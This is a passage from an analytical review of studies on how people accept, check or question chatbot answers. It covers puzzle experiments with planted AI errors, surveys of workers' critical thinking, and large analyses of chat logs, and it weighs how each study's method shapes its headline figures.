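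When the AI was right, it was especially useful to people in a hurry. Under the time limit, participants solved 32.6% of the puzzles they had to do without AI, while those who used the chat at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles on which the AI was right.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so their reliance on the AI was better calibrated and not just lower.

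The effect on accuracy is less encouraging. Each participant also solved one puzzle without AI, which provides a baseline for both groups.

| | Solved without AI | Solved when the AI was right | Solved when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Motivated participants were much better at the puzzles, so their accuracy had further to fall. A wrong answer from the AI lowered it by 18.7 points from baseline, compared with 11.7 points in the control group. With only one baseline puzzle per person, the difference between these drops may well be chance. But there is no sign in these figures that payment and feedback reduced the damage from wrong answers, even though rejections doubled.

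Someone who has worked out that the pen costs 10 cents can easily reject "20 cents". If payment leads more people to do the sum, more of them will reject the wrong answer, even if they are no better at examining what a chatbot tells them. An AI that is right half the time is also useful mainly to people who are making little effort. The motivated group solved 63.3% of the puzzles with the AI and 64.2% without it, whereas the control group solved 49.6% with it and 42.4% without it.

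Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, but the other teams varied them separately. Marcoccia and colleagues offered payment without feedback, which had a modest effect. Among people with AI, payment raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 1.7% to 7.8% and the share of right answers from 10.5% to 16.0% (see the table of film answers). People also asked for advice slightly less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Under the payment rule, the average participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and the average participant without AI about 3 cents. Anyone who answered "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing. Ten cents is a weak incentive, and these people also had no way to find out that the advice was bad.

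Jones and colleagues varied feedback without paying for right answers. In their third experiment, students first discussed four questions with an AI that was either right every time or wrong every time. The AI then argued for the wrong answer on a question the student was confidently right about.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer after each question | 67% switched | 21% switched |
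| Students received no feedback | 38% switched | 48% switched |

Feedback protected students from an AI with a bad record. Without it, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the AI's influence, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The instructions warned students that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically, but this didn't make up for the missing feedback.

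Feedback also had a drawback. Students who had seen the AI proved right four times were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong. They had learned something useful about how reliable the AI was, but this did not help them recognise its error. Users of a good chatbot are usually in the same position, because they see many right answers before a wrong one.

Most users also get less feedback than these students did. A programmer finds out within seconds that the code does not run. A person who changes her diet or pension plan on a chatbot's advice may wait years for a result, and even then other causes could explain it.

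### When people can look things up

The participants in these experiments had little chance to check an answer. The researchers asked them to avoid outside sources, or did not record whether they used any. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let 199 people use any website or other AI tool, and recorded their visits with a browser extension. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

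Many people checked the chatbot's answers. Of the participants, 82 visited at least one website other than an AI tool for all six questions, while 63 never visited one. Only 13% neither wrote to the chatbot nor opened any other page during the experiment. This is much more activity than the puzzle experiments might suggest, although the sample probably overstates it. The researchers excluded people who had agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, a sensible precaution against careless participants that may also have removed the most passive users. The sample also lacks people who refuse to install a tracking extension.

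Participants were no more likely to visit other websites when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but mostly they either checked every answer or checked none. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked some answers and not others, depending on the circumstances, but browser records show that only 54 visited non-AI websites for some questions and not others. Some of the 115 may have varied their use of AI tools instead.

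Visiting more websites was not associated with more correct answers. This may be because Yazan and colleagues chose topics on which sources conflict and planted the most common misleading answer from the search results. For instance, the chatbot said that Asian elephants were the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins had done so five years earlier, but the elephant study became more famous and several websites describe it as the first. A participant who looked this up could easily have found websites that repeated the chatbot's mistake. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools did better than the rest, but they did no better on the questions for which they used these tools more than usual, so the advantage may reflect the kind of person who uses them.

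Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Compared with people of average trust, those one standard deviation above average had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, and about 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong. The two effects cancelled out over all six questions, so overall accuracy alone would have shown no effect of trust. People with high trust also checked other websites less. The direction of cause is uncertain, because participants rated their trust at the end, when those who had caught the chatbot in a mistake may already have trusted it less.

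Half of the participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which began each answer with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high as with the neutral version. Yazan and colleagues regard this as a hidden cause of overreliance. But warmth raised agreement with right answers by almost as much, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The simpler reading is that people agree somewhat more with a friendly chatbot, whether it is right or wrong. Warmth did not noticeably change how often participants checked its answers.

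### From planted errors to everyday errors

In an interview with Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, Shaw called the puzzle experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon", not a full account of how people use AI. He also argued that researchers should let people decide whether to open a live chat, because showing them an AI's answer is a different situation. The puzzle experiments support his argument, since people left the chat closed on nearly half of the puzzles, a choice they would not have had if everyone were shown the answer.

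The follow rate also depends on which errors the researchers plant. Hardly anyone would have believed GPT-4o if it had said that the pen costs $50. The teams chose mistakes that people make anyway, film details that few people remember, and misconceptions that are common on the web. There is therefore no single follow rate, and the 80% figure applies only to tempting mistakes on puzzles designed to elicit them.

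Everyday errors could be easier or harder to catch than planted ones. People often ask about their own lives and work, where they know facts that contradict a bad answer, and they may have more than 20 cents at stake. But a good model's remaining mistakes are probably concentrated in difficult or obscure subjects, where users know least.

A high follow rate for wrong answers also doesn't mean that people would be better off without the chatbot. In the first puzzle experiment, accuracy was 31.5% when the AI was wrong and 71.0% when it was right. If people behaved the same way however reliable the AI was, they would do better with it than without it as long as it was right on more than

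(45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 36%

of the puzzles. GPT-4o needed hidden instructions to be wrong half the time.

The number of errors people adopt depends on both the follow rate and how many errors there are. Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten questions a day, 2% of the answers are wrong, and she follows 80% of the wrong ones. She then adopts about one wrong answer a week. If she followed only 40%, she would adopt about one every two weeks. But her follow rate would probably rise above 80% when errors are this rare, because she would have less reason to look closely.

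To measure the rate under these conditions, researchers would have to plant errors about as rarely as real ones occur. With a 2% error rate, they would need 5,000 consultations to observe 100 wrong answers, compared with 200 if the AI were wrong half the time. Realistic experiments are therefore expensive, and planted errors in a real clinic or law office could also hurt someone.

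## Surveys, interviews and self-ratings: how people judge answers and how well they know it

Experiments with planted errors show how many wrong answers people accept, but usually not what they were thinking at the time. Researchers can learn more by listening to people while they use a chatbot, or by asking them about it later. Both methods depend on people noticing what they do and reporting it honestly.

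### Answers that sound right

Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, asked 22 people to think aloud while they looked up answers to four health questions, such as whether traction helps with low back pain. Each person could use a web search engine, a chat with GPT-3.5 (an older OpenAI model), or both, side by side on the same screen.

Three participants judged the chatbot's replies by how plausible, clear and complete they seemed, and by whether they answered exactly what was asked. One accepted a reply by saying, "That actually sounds logical, so with that, it's basically already answered." Another noticed that the chatbot gave no sources and said this made the answer impossible to verify, then laughed and decided to trust it completely anyway. A third, who got the question wrong, praised the chatbot's concise answers as "much more reliable".

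When judging web pages, fourteen of them looked at where a page came from, and seven looked at how old it was. These are shortcuts too, but a page from a medical research organisation is more likely to be right than one from a shop. A false answer from a chatbot, however, can be as tidy as a true one.

Participants used the chatbot alone for 17 of the 88 tasks (22 people answered four questions each). In 16 of these, the researchers recorded no attempt to verify the answer. In the other, the participant asked the chatbot which studies supported its claim and ended up with the right answer. When participants used only web search, they considered the source in 16 of 26 tasks.

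Even so, people who verified in some way were no more likely to be right (the correlation was 0.03), although they may have verified more when the question was hard. Two of the four treatments do not work, and the questions about them were especially difficult. Participants answered 27 of 44 correctly before searching and only 11 of 44 afterwards, while their confidence rose, as it did in the planted-error experiments. Judging from the published percentages, people who used only web search got 5 or 6 out of 11 right, and people who used the chatbot, alone or with web search, got 5 or 6 out of 33. The chatbot may not have caused the difference, since people often turned to it after a search had failed.

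### What workers report about their own thinking

The 22 people who answered someone else's health questions may behave differently at work. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three real tasks, if possible one where the AI created something, one where it provided information and one where it gave advice. After discarding vague and duplicate descriptions, the researchers had 936 examples.

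For each example, the researchers asked whether the person had done any critical thinking, and why. They had first explained the term with illustrations such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of code. People answered yes for 555 examples, or 59%.

This measure captures some careful use that doesn't show in the finished work, such as Pete's with the lease. But Lee and colleagues also use "critical thinking" to cover more than critical engagement. It includes writing or revising prompts, which 30 people mentioned, and adjusting the style of the output, which 45 mentioned. More people described checking the output, with 125 testing it against a clear criterion, such as whether the code ran, and 114 comparing it with an outside source. One nurse checked a leaflet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines.

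The workers also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output. Lee and colleagues put all three ratings into one statistical model. Each additional point of confidence in the AI was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking (the coefficient was −0.69, and *e*^−0.69 ≈ 0.50). Each additional point of self-confidence was associated with 30% higher odds, and each point of confidence in evaluating the output with 36% higher odds. For someone with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking, one more point of confidence in the AI corresponds to a chance of about 43%, and one more point of self-confidence to about 66%.

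Confidence in AI may stop people from thinking, but the same pattern would appear if workers sensibly skipped checks on tasks that the AI does well. People who rarely check also rarely find mistakes, which would keep their confidence high. The self-confidence result fits the idea that people need to know a subject before they can see what to question. It could also mean that self-confident people more readily describe what they do as critical thinking.

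Lee and colleagues also asked whether AI had changed the effort involved in six kinds of thinking, from recalling facts to evaluating the quality of work. In their written answers, people described spending less time gathering information and more time verifying it, or less time solving a problem and more time fitting the AI's solution into their own project.

The ratings support a milder version of this. People reported that evaluation took more effort with AI in 16% of the examples, compared with 4% or 5% for each of the other kinds of thinking. But they reported that it took less effort in 55%. Evaluation became a larger share of the work mostly because the effort spent on other thinking fell even more. It is also unclear what "less effort" means. Lee and colleagues note that the AI may have helped people do the same thinking, it may have done the thinking for them, or people may have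 thought less.

### Two thirds say they always check facts

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, whose answers suggest that checking is normal. When asked what kinds of output they always verify, 68.0% selected factual content, 51.6% numbers and 47.7% work-related output. Only 8.5% said they rarely verify. In a separate question, 67.3% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it.

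Taken literally, the first figure means that two thirds of these people check every fact they get from a chatbot. This is hard to believe, since about the same proportion use one every day. Some of them probably meant that facts are what they check when they check anything. Others may have given the answer that sounded responsible, a risk that Pyae acknowledges. The workers in the other survey had just read examples of good critical thinking, which may have put them under similar pressure.

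As a rough comparison, browser records collected by Yazan and colleagues show that 41% of their participants visited non-AI websites for every question, and 32% never did. We can't use the gap between these figures and Pyae's 68.0% and 8.5% to measure exaggeration, because Yazan's participants were different people with little at stake, and some of them checked with other AI tools. But their own accounts of their checking did not match their browser records very well.

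Pyae found no relationship between how much people trusted chatbots and how much they said they verified (the correlation was 0.01), and argues that checking has become a routine, like proofreading. This seems to contradict what Lee and colleagues found about confidence in the AI, but they also found that general trust in AI was unrelated to critical thinking once they accounted for confidence in the AI at the particular task. A person can trust chatbots in general and still look up every reference they provide. Pyae asked only one question about trust and one about verification, so he could easily have missed a weak relationship. In the browser records, people who trusted chatbots more did visit fewer websites.

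Neither sample represents chatbot users in general. Pyae recruited volunteers from technology-oriented online communities; 70% were students, and about three quarters came from computing or engineering. Lee and colleagues used a paid research platform, and 72% of their participants were under 35. Participants in both studies were mainly regular users, who may have learned from experience which answers need checking, or may have stopped worrying about checking them.

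In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their trust in AI, their use of it and their habits of thought in coursework. On average, students whose AI use was one standard deviation above the mean reported 0.66 standard deviations less reflection, 0.41 less critical thinking and 0.21 less need to understand why something works.

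Choudhuri and colleagues suspect a "cognitive debt cycle", in which using AI weakens these habits and leads students to rely on it even more. But students who never liked puzzling over their coursework also have a good reason to use AI, and a survey conducted at one point in time cannot show which came first. In *From Critical Thinking to Passive Acceptance*, Zuin and Donadel (2026) made the opposite assumption, treating critical thinking as a trait that students bring with them. They asked 332 Italian students who used AI how often they used its output unmodified. Their results suggest that a disposition to think critically protects students from doing this, but that on some tasks it protects them less when they are tired of making decisions. Both teams measured critical thinking with versions of the same questionnaire. AI use could plausibly weaken critical thinking, weaker critical thinking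 could plausibly lead students to rely more on AI, and both could happen at once.

Choudhuri and colleagues also found that students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers were more prone to disengage. The workers, by contrast, reported more critical thinking when they felt confident, but they were rating their confidence in the task, whereas the students were rating their confidence with the tool. Someone who is good with computers may feel well equipped to use a chatbot for tax advice without knowing any more about tax.

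### Estimating one's own score

Researchers can test self-knowledge more directly by asking people how many questions they got right and comparing this with the actual number. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) did this with 20 logic problems from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. In the first study, 246 people worked with GPT-4o next to each problem and had to send it at least one prompt.

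These people solved 13.0 problems on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without AI. They thought they had solved 16.5, and that they would have solved 11.6 on their own. They credited the AI with a gain of almost five problems, but their average was only about three and a half higher than the earlier sample's. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65, so people would have done slightly better, on average, by submitting its answers.

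The second study, with 452 people, included a group without AI and promised everyone a bonus of 50 pence for an accurate estimate.

| | Problems solved | Problems they thought they had solved | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

AI raised actual and estimated scores by about the same amount, and people without AI overestimated themselves just as much. The title of Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore too strong. In the first study, a statistical model showed about twice as much bias with AI as in the earlier sample, but the second study is a fairer comparison because both groups took the test under the same conditions and with the same bonus.

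The AI group looks worse at judging its own work if we compare the errors people expected with the errors they made. Its members made 6.7 errors on average and expected 2.9, or about 43%. People without AI made 10.3 and expected 6.4, or about 62%. People who use AI may therefore make fewer mistakes but also be less likely to suspect the ones they make.

People were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. After each problem, they rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. In the second study, the AI group averaged 86 for right answers and 83 for wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person were compared at random, the person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Without AI, the figure was 61%. People with AI were more confident overall, but no worse at recognising their wrong answers.

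Normally, people who do badly on such tests overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues report that this effect disappeared when people used AI. They base this on a model that separates a general tendency to overestimate from random error in judging one's own skill. In the raw figures, the lowest scorers with AI still overestimated themselves more than the highest scorers did, by 4.5 problems compared with 1.7 in the first study. Participants' scores were also so close to GPT-4o's that they had less variation in skill to misjudge.

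Participants who used AI also completed a questionnaire about their AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies, but they did not solve more problems.

This relationship is weak and accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The literacy scores were also self-ratings, and people who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their logic score. The researchers could not rule this out because they did not collect literacy ratings from people who solved the problems without AI. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on judging AI critically and using it in practice, had even weaker links with overestimation, and only one of the four correlations was statistically significant. Still, nothing in these results suggests that knowing about AI makes people better at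 judging their own work with it.

### Did people stop after one prompt?

Aalto University also reports that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. The chat logs from the first study contain 11,944 prompts from 246 people who each worked on 20 problems, an average of 2.4 prompts per problem. Both can be true if some people wrote many more prompts than others. For instance, if 60% of the problems received a single prompt, the rest would have averaged about 4.6.

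The researchers filtered out prompts that mostly repeated the text of the problem, which participants could copy with a button. Only 3,074 prompts remained, or about 0.6 per problem, so on many problems people probably sent nothing in their own words. The remaining prompts included greetings, questions about particular answer options and requests for clarification. When asked how they had used the chatbot, 59% gave descriptions that the researchers classed as high trust, such as pasting in the question and taking the answer without further inquiry. Another 22% said they had worked out an answer themselves and used the chatbot to check it.

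Stopping after one prompt is unlikely to explain much of the overconfidence, because the group without AI sent no prompts and overestimated their scores by the same amount. A second question might have exposed a gap in the AI's reasoning or the user's. But the study did not vary the number of prompts, so people who wrote more may have differed in other ways or been working on harder problems. The 31 people who described the chatbot as a partner also overestimated their scores, by about five problems. That is more than the average, but the group is too small for the difference to mean much.

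Aalto University calls the benefit of requiring several prompts only "plausible". Researchers could test it by randomly assigning people to send one prompt or three, then comparing each group's estimates of their scores with their actual scores. They would also need to control what the extra prompts contain, since asking three times for the same answer would probably teach people nothing about their own performance.

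### Why people say they check, or don't

Self-reports are more useful for learning about people's reasons. When Lee and colleagues asked workers what led them to think critically, 116 cited avoiding bad consequences, 74 cited improving their work and 13 cited improving their skills. One pharmacist double-checked documents for a professional review because a mistake could have led to a suspension.

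Workers' reasons for not checking answers closely match the theories of why people accept them. Some weighed whether checking was worth the time and effort; 55 described a task as trivial, and 44 lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota used AI to save time and could not spend that time thinking about the result. Eleven thought that checking was someone else's job, including a marketing writer whose colleagues verified the text.

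Others wanted to check answers but had trouble doing so, as Omar did with his lease. Fifty-eight people said they had trouble checking an answer, often because they did not know the subject well enough, and 72 had trouble improving an answer even when they could see that something was wrong with it. One programmer kept getting the same wrong fix after asking for a different one.

The largest group, 83 people, trusted or relied on the AI for the task. Some had good reasons, such as the AI's long record of correct answers to simple questions. But one, who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional, said "I just never thought about it". This is close to what Shaw and Nave mean by surrender, although it may also have been a sensible habit for such a small task.

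People are probably better at reporting a decision than at reporting not having made one. A worker can remember being short of time, but she is less likely to remember that a well-written paragraph made checking seem unnecessary. Mayerhofer and colleagues could record "sounds logical" because their participants spoke as they read. A questionnaire completed weeks later is likely to make people's reasons seem more deliberate than they were.

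These counts also don't measure how common each reason is. People wrote their answers freely, so someone who was short of time but wrote about something else does not appear among the 44. The 59% of examples with critical thinking has a similar problem, because the workers chose which tasks to describe. Suppose a consultant carefully checks three client reports in a week and sends 60 emails that ChatGPT wrote and she barely read. If she describes only the reports, she truthfully reports critical thinking in every example, although she did it in only 3 of 63 tasks. To estimate how often she checks, researchers would have to sample at random from all the tasks she used the chatbot for.

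## Conversation records: how often users follow up, question or rework answers

A chat log would include all 63 of the consultant's tasks and everything she typed about them, so it wouldn't be skewed by what she happens to remember. Some logs come from people who agreed to publish their chats. Others belong to AI companies, which may share only summary statistics. Because hundreds of thousands of conversations are too many to read, researchers use an AI model to sort them into categories, then check a small sample by hand.

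Three large analyses of such logs give very different impressions, in large part because the researchers counted different things. In one, about 5% of users' messages show reasoning about the material. In another, users refine their work with the AI in 86% of conversations. In the third, users usually rework what the AI gives them.

### One message in twenty

Chen and colleagues analysed 128,569 conversations about coding or writing from three public collections. The largest, WildChat, contains chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing them. Each conversation had at least four messages, including the chatbot's. An AI model labelled the 491,685 user messages with the levels adapted from ICAP.

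It found "cognitive engagement" in 31.9% of the messages, but this category includes even acknowledgements such as "Thanks, that makes sense." Constructive engagement, in which users test, revise or extend an idea, appeared in 4.9%. For example, asking whether the same bug would occur under different conditions counted as constructive, while asking the chatbot to convert its answer into a command counted as active.

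The other 68% of messages were not necessarily passive. About 26% of all user messages opened a conversation, so there was no answer to engage with yet, and many later messages started a new task. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that, in longer WildChat conversations, 27% of user messages were opening requests and 40% were new requests. Only about a third responded to what the chatbot had written, and most of these asked for another attempt and gave feedback on the last one. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that a similar share of messages, 30.5%, gave concrete feedback.

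Programmers looked more engaged than writers. In the three collections, 45% to 50% of messages about code showed some engagement and 5% to 15% were constructive, compared with 15% to 33% and 2% to 5% of messages about writing. Some of the gap may reflect how much reasoning people type rather than how much they do. When code fails, the error message gives the user something specific to ask about, whereas a writer can request a new version of a weak paragraph without explaining what was wrong with it.

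Constructive messages were also more common when the chatbot supported the user's work instead of only delivering a result. In WildChat conversations about code, 10.1% of user messages were constructive if the chatbot had offered such support at least once, compared with 5.6% if it had not. Among conversations with support, the odds of a constructive message were 2.8 times as high when the chatbot gave explanations, twice as high when it gave feedback, and about 30% lower when it asked questions.

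This doesn't show that explanations made people think. A chatbot can only give feedback on an attempt if the user has made one, so feedback is partly a sign that the user was already doing some of the work. When Chen and colleagues accounted for the user's previous message, explanations still predicted more constructive replies, but feedback predicted slightly fewer. The result for questions is weaker still, because human reviewers agreed with only 54% of the "questioning" labels they checked. Experiments that assign people to a chatbot that asks questions are a much better test.

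### Refining an answer and questioning it

Users look far more active in Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026). The company used an AI model to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier replies to refine their work instead of accepting the first answer and moving on.

All of these conversations had several rounds, so the sample excluded anyone who took the first answer and left. Users can also refine an answer without checking it, as Omar's letter to the landlord shows.

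Anthropic found that users who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and 4 times as likely to notice missing context. It advises people to stay in the conversation and push back. But questioning an answer already continues the conversation, so the behaviours would occur together even if refining never led anyone to question anything. Anthropic acknowledges that these are correlations and plans to study whether encouraging longer exchanges makes people more critical.

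In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what the company calls an artifact, such as an app, a document or a piece of code. Users gave more directions in these conversations. They were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5) and provide examples (13.4). Refinement was also 9.7 points more common, which works out at about 94% with an artifact and 85% without one. But users were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1).

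How much these drops matter depends on how common the behaviours are to begin with. The ten behaviours other than refinement appeared in about 25% of conversations on average. A drop of 3.7 points in fact-checking would eliminate about one check in seven if people check facts 25% of the time, and more than one in three if they check 10% of the time.

Anthropic suggests that users may treat work that looks finished as finished, as the fluency account predicts. It also offers two less worrying explanations, that facts may matter less in designing an app than in a legal analysis, and that people may test an artifact by using it. Pressing every button in a new app, for example, tests it more thoroughly than asking Claude whether it works.

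### Reworking is the most common response

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people are not passive by default. The researchers, at Stanford University, studied 249,834 randomly sampled conversations with Claude from two weeks in April and May 2026. They wrote questions for classifying the conversations, and Anthropic had an AI model answer them. To protect users' privacy, the researchers received only totals for groups of conversations.

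The model sorted conversations by whether the user mainly took the output unchanged, asked for explanations, adapted it substantially to their own situation, criticised it and requested specific changes, or rejected it. It also rated the stakes, from private notes that are easy to discard to contracts and legal filings. About a third of the conversations had no task to rate.

Adapting the AI's answer was the most common response at every level of stakes. Its share rose from 46% for the least important tasks to 60% at the second-highest level, then fell to 52% at the highest. Unmodified use fell from 21% to 13% as the stakes rose, and outright rejection never exceeded 2%. Conversations about the most important tasks were nearly twice as long as those about the least important.

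These figures make it unlikely that most people just paste in a question and copy out the answer. The sample is large, recent and drawn from ordinary consumer accounts, and users seem to respond to risk in the direction that rational delegation predicts. But the labels could also be interpreted in several less flattering ways.

"Adapting" includes refining the output through back-and-forth with Claude, so most of Omar's requests would qualify. The model was supposed to record unmodified use only if the user asked no follow-up questions. Complicated tasks take more messages, which would reduce recorded unmodified use even if nobody became more careful. The model could also answer "not applicable" when it couldn't tell how the user had engaged, and it might have done so for a one-question chat like Ruth's instead of recording unmodified use.

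The results at the highest stakes are ambiguous too. Users adapted and criticised answers less often than at the level below, and requests for explanation rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues write in their results that users examine the output most closely before relying on it, but in their conclusion they worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. Someone with a contract to sign may ask for an explanation to judge the advice or to learn how to follow it.

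The finding that humans lead 72% of conversations deserves less weight. Under the published definition, the model had to choose "human leads, AI assists" if the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task." A patient who lists his symptoms, answers Claude's questions and follows its advice uncritically has provided necessary input, but he has hardly led. An AI can make slides from one prompt but needs a patient to describe his symptoms, which may explain why it worked mostly alone in 58.7% of conversations about making presentations and only 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance.

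### Learning from Claude

Shao and colleagues also report that Claude taught the user something in 67% of the 175,000 conversations in which the user seemed to want to learn, equivalent to about 47% of all conversations in the sample. This measure describes what Claude did, and a user can receive a clear explanation without learning from it.

The researchers then compared 19 countries using an index of how prepared each government is for AI. Claude taught at similar rates everywhere, but users in countries with higher scores asked for explanations more often (correlation 0.54) and used output unmodified less often (−0.46). People seem to use the same product in different ways. With only 19 countries, though, a few unusual ones could produce much of this pattern, and the second correlation was barely statistically significant. People in different countries may also use Claude for different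 tasks.

### Follow-ups often mean that something went wrong

People follow up partly because the first answer was inadequate. In a pilot for *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported on their own conversations, 61.5% of which included at least one follow-up. They said the AI had failed in 30.0% of the conversations with a follow-up, compared with 12.0% of those without. This difference suggests that longer conversations do not simply reflect deeper interest.

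Shao and colleagues found friction in 49.7% of conversations. They use the term for anything that slows the user down, such as a vague request, a misunderstanding or a false answer. Users took active steps to recover in 78.7% of these cases, most often by correcting the misunderstanding or rewording the request. This is good evidence that people do not just give up, but weaker evidence that they scrutinize answers, because the active steps also included pasting in a document that Claude could not open and pressuring Claude to do something it had refused to do.

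When users challenged Claude's reasoning, 81.5% of the conversations ended productively according to the model's labels, and when they corrected a factual error, 76.8% did. Rewording a request was less successful. Objecting seems to help, although people who can identify a flaw in an argument probably know the subject well and might have done better anyway.

Users often don't object when an AI's response fails. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had AI models look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The models flagged 62,557 conversations, and in 79% of these the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. The share was 50% in flagged conversations with more than one user message. Users who didn't object weren't necessarily fooled, since some may have noticed the problem and closed the window in annoyance.

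The WildChat conversations in that analysis used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the original requests. The newer models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. The second result was almost inevitable because the researchers used only conversations with a single user message, so users had no chance to complain.

A further analysis, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), used about 27,000 WildChat conversations to compare users whom an AI model had rated as more or less skilled with AI. The most skilled users had at least one failure in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled. But 22% of the most skilled users' failures were invisible, compared with 86% of the least skilled users'. An invisible failure therefore occurred in about 14% of the most skilled users' conversations and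 21% of the least skilled users', even though the skilled users attempted harder tasks.

This fits the idea that active users notice more, but the evidence is partly circular. The AI model rated people as skilled when they refined and criticised answers, which are the actions that make a failure visible. Highly skilled users were also rare in the sample.

### Counting checks and objections

Refinement and friction are indirect signs of scrutiny. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) measured scrutiny more directly. They studied 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, taken from WildChat and ShareChat, two of the collections that Chen and colleagues used. In 368,644 pairs, the answer contained something that could be checked and the user responded to it. In 28.7% of these, the user asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") or disputed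 the answer.

This is a lot of visible scrutiny, and it is probably the best single figure for how often people question a checkable answer when they reply to it. As a share of all the pairs, it is about 22%. The last answer in a conversation has no reply, so it doesn't form a pair. If each of the 98,007 conversations ended with one such answer, users visibly questioned about 18% of all the answers they received.

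Much of the overall rate of checking came from a minority of conversations in which the user kept questioning. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the tenth with the most scrutiny had a check or an objection in more than 70% of exchanges. Such conversations were more common when the user had started with a technical problem (14.0%) or a search for information (12.4%) than with a writing task (5.2%).

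Users have few sources inside the chat to check answers against. In 31.9% of the relevant pairs, the answer appealed to research, experts or another authority, though the word patterns used to detect this were often wrong. Only 1.3% of answers included a web address, but the true share may be higher because chat exports can lose links that users saw on screen.

### Why the figures differ

Consider Omar's request to make the letter to his landlord friendlier. The four research teams would probably classify it in four different ways.

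| | What the researchers counted | Main result | Omar's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | User messages | 4.9% constructive | Active, but not constructive |
| Anthropic | Conversations with several rounds | 85.7% with refinement | Refinement |
| Shao and colleagues | Conversations, by the user's main response | 46% to 60% adapting | Adapting |
| Biswas and Lin | Replies to checkable answers | 28.7% checking or objecting | Accepting |

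All of these labels are correct, because Omar changed the output but accepted what it said about the law. Writers will cite the second or third row if they want to show that users are active, or the first if they want to show the opposite.

Counting messages also produces lower figures than counting conversations. The conversations in the first row contained 3.8 user messages on average. If each message had an independent 4.9% chance of being constructive, the share of conversations with at least one constructive message would be

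1 − (1 − 0.049)^3.8 ≈ 17%.

So "one message in twenty" and "one conversation in six" could describe the same behaviour. The true share of conversations with a constructive message is probably lower than 17%, because constructive messages cluster. The odds that a user's next message was constructive were almost nine times as high after a constructive message as after one that showed no engagement. Even if each of the 24,227 constructive messages came from a different conversation, the share would be only 18.8%.

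Excluding short chats has an even larger effect. In the sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations, 63% contained a single user message. If the same were true of Claude, and 85.7% of the remaining conversations involved refinement, the share for all conversations would be 0.37 × 0.857, or about 32%. We don't know how many Claude conversations end after one message, and the proportion seems to vary between datasets, since only 38.5% of conversations in the *MonitrLLM* pilot had no follow-up. But excluding short chats can account for most of the difference between finding that a majority of users are active and finding that a minority are.

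A user who leaves after one answer may have good reason to be satisfied, as Pete did. Excluding single-message chats removes users who gave up or accepted everything, but also those who needed nothing more. Counting all these chats as passive would be just as misleading as excluding them.

### Who is in the logs

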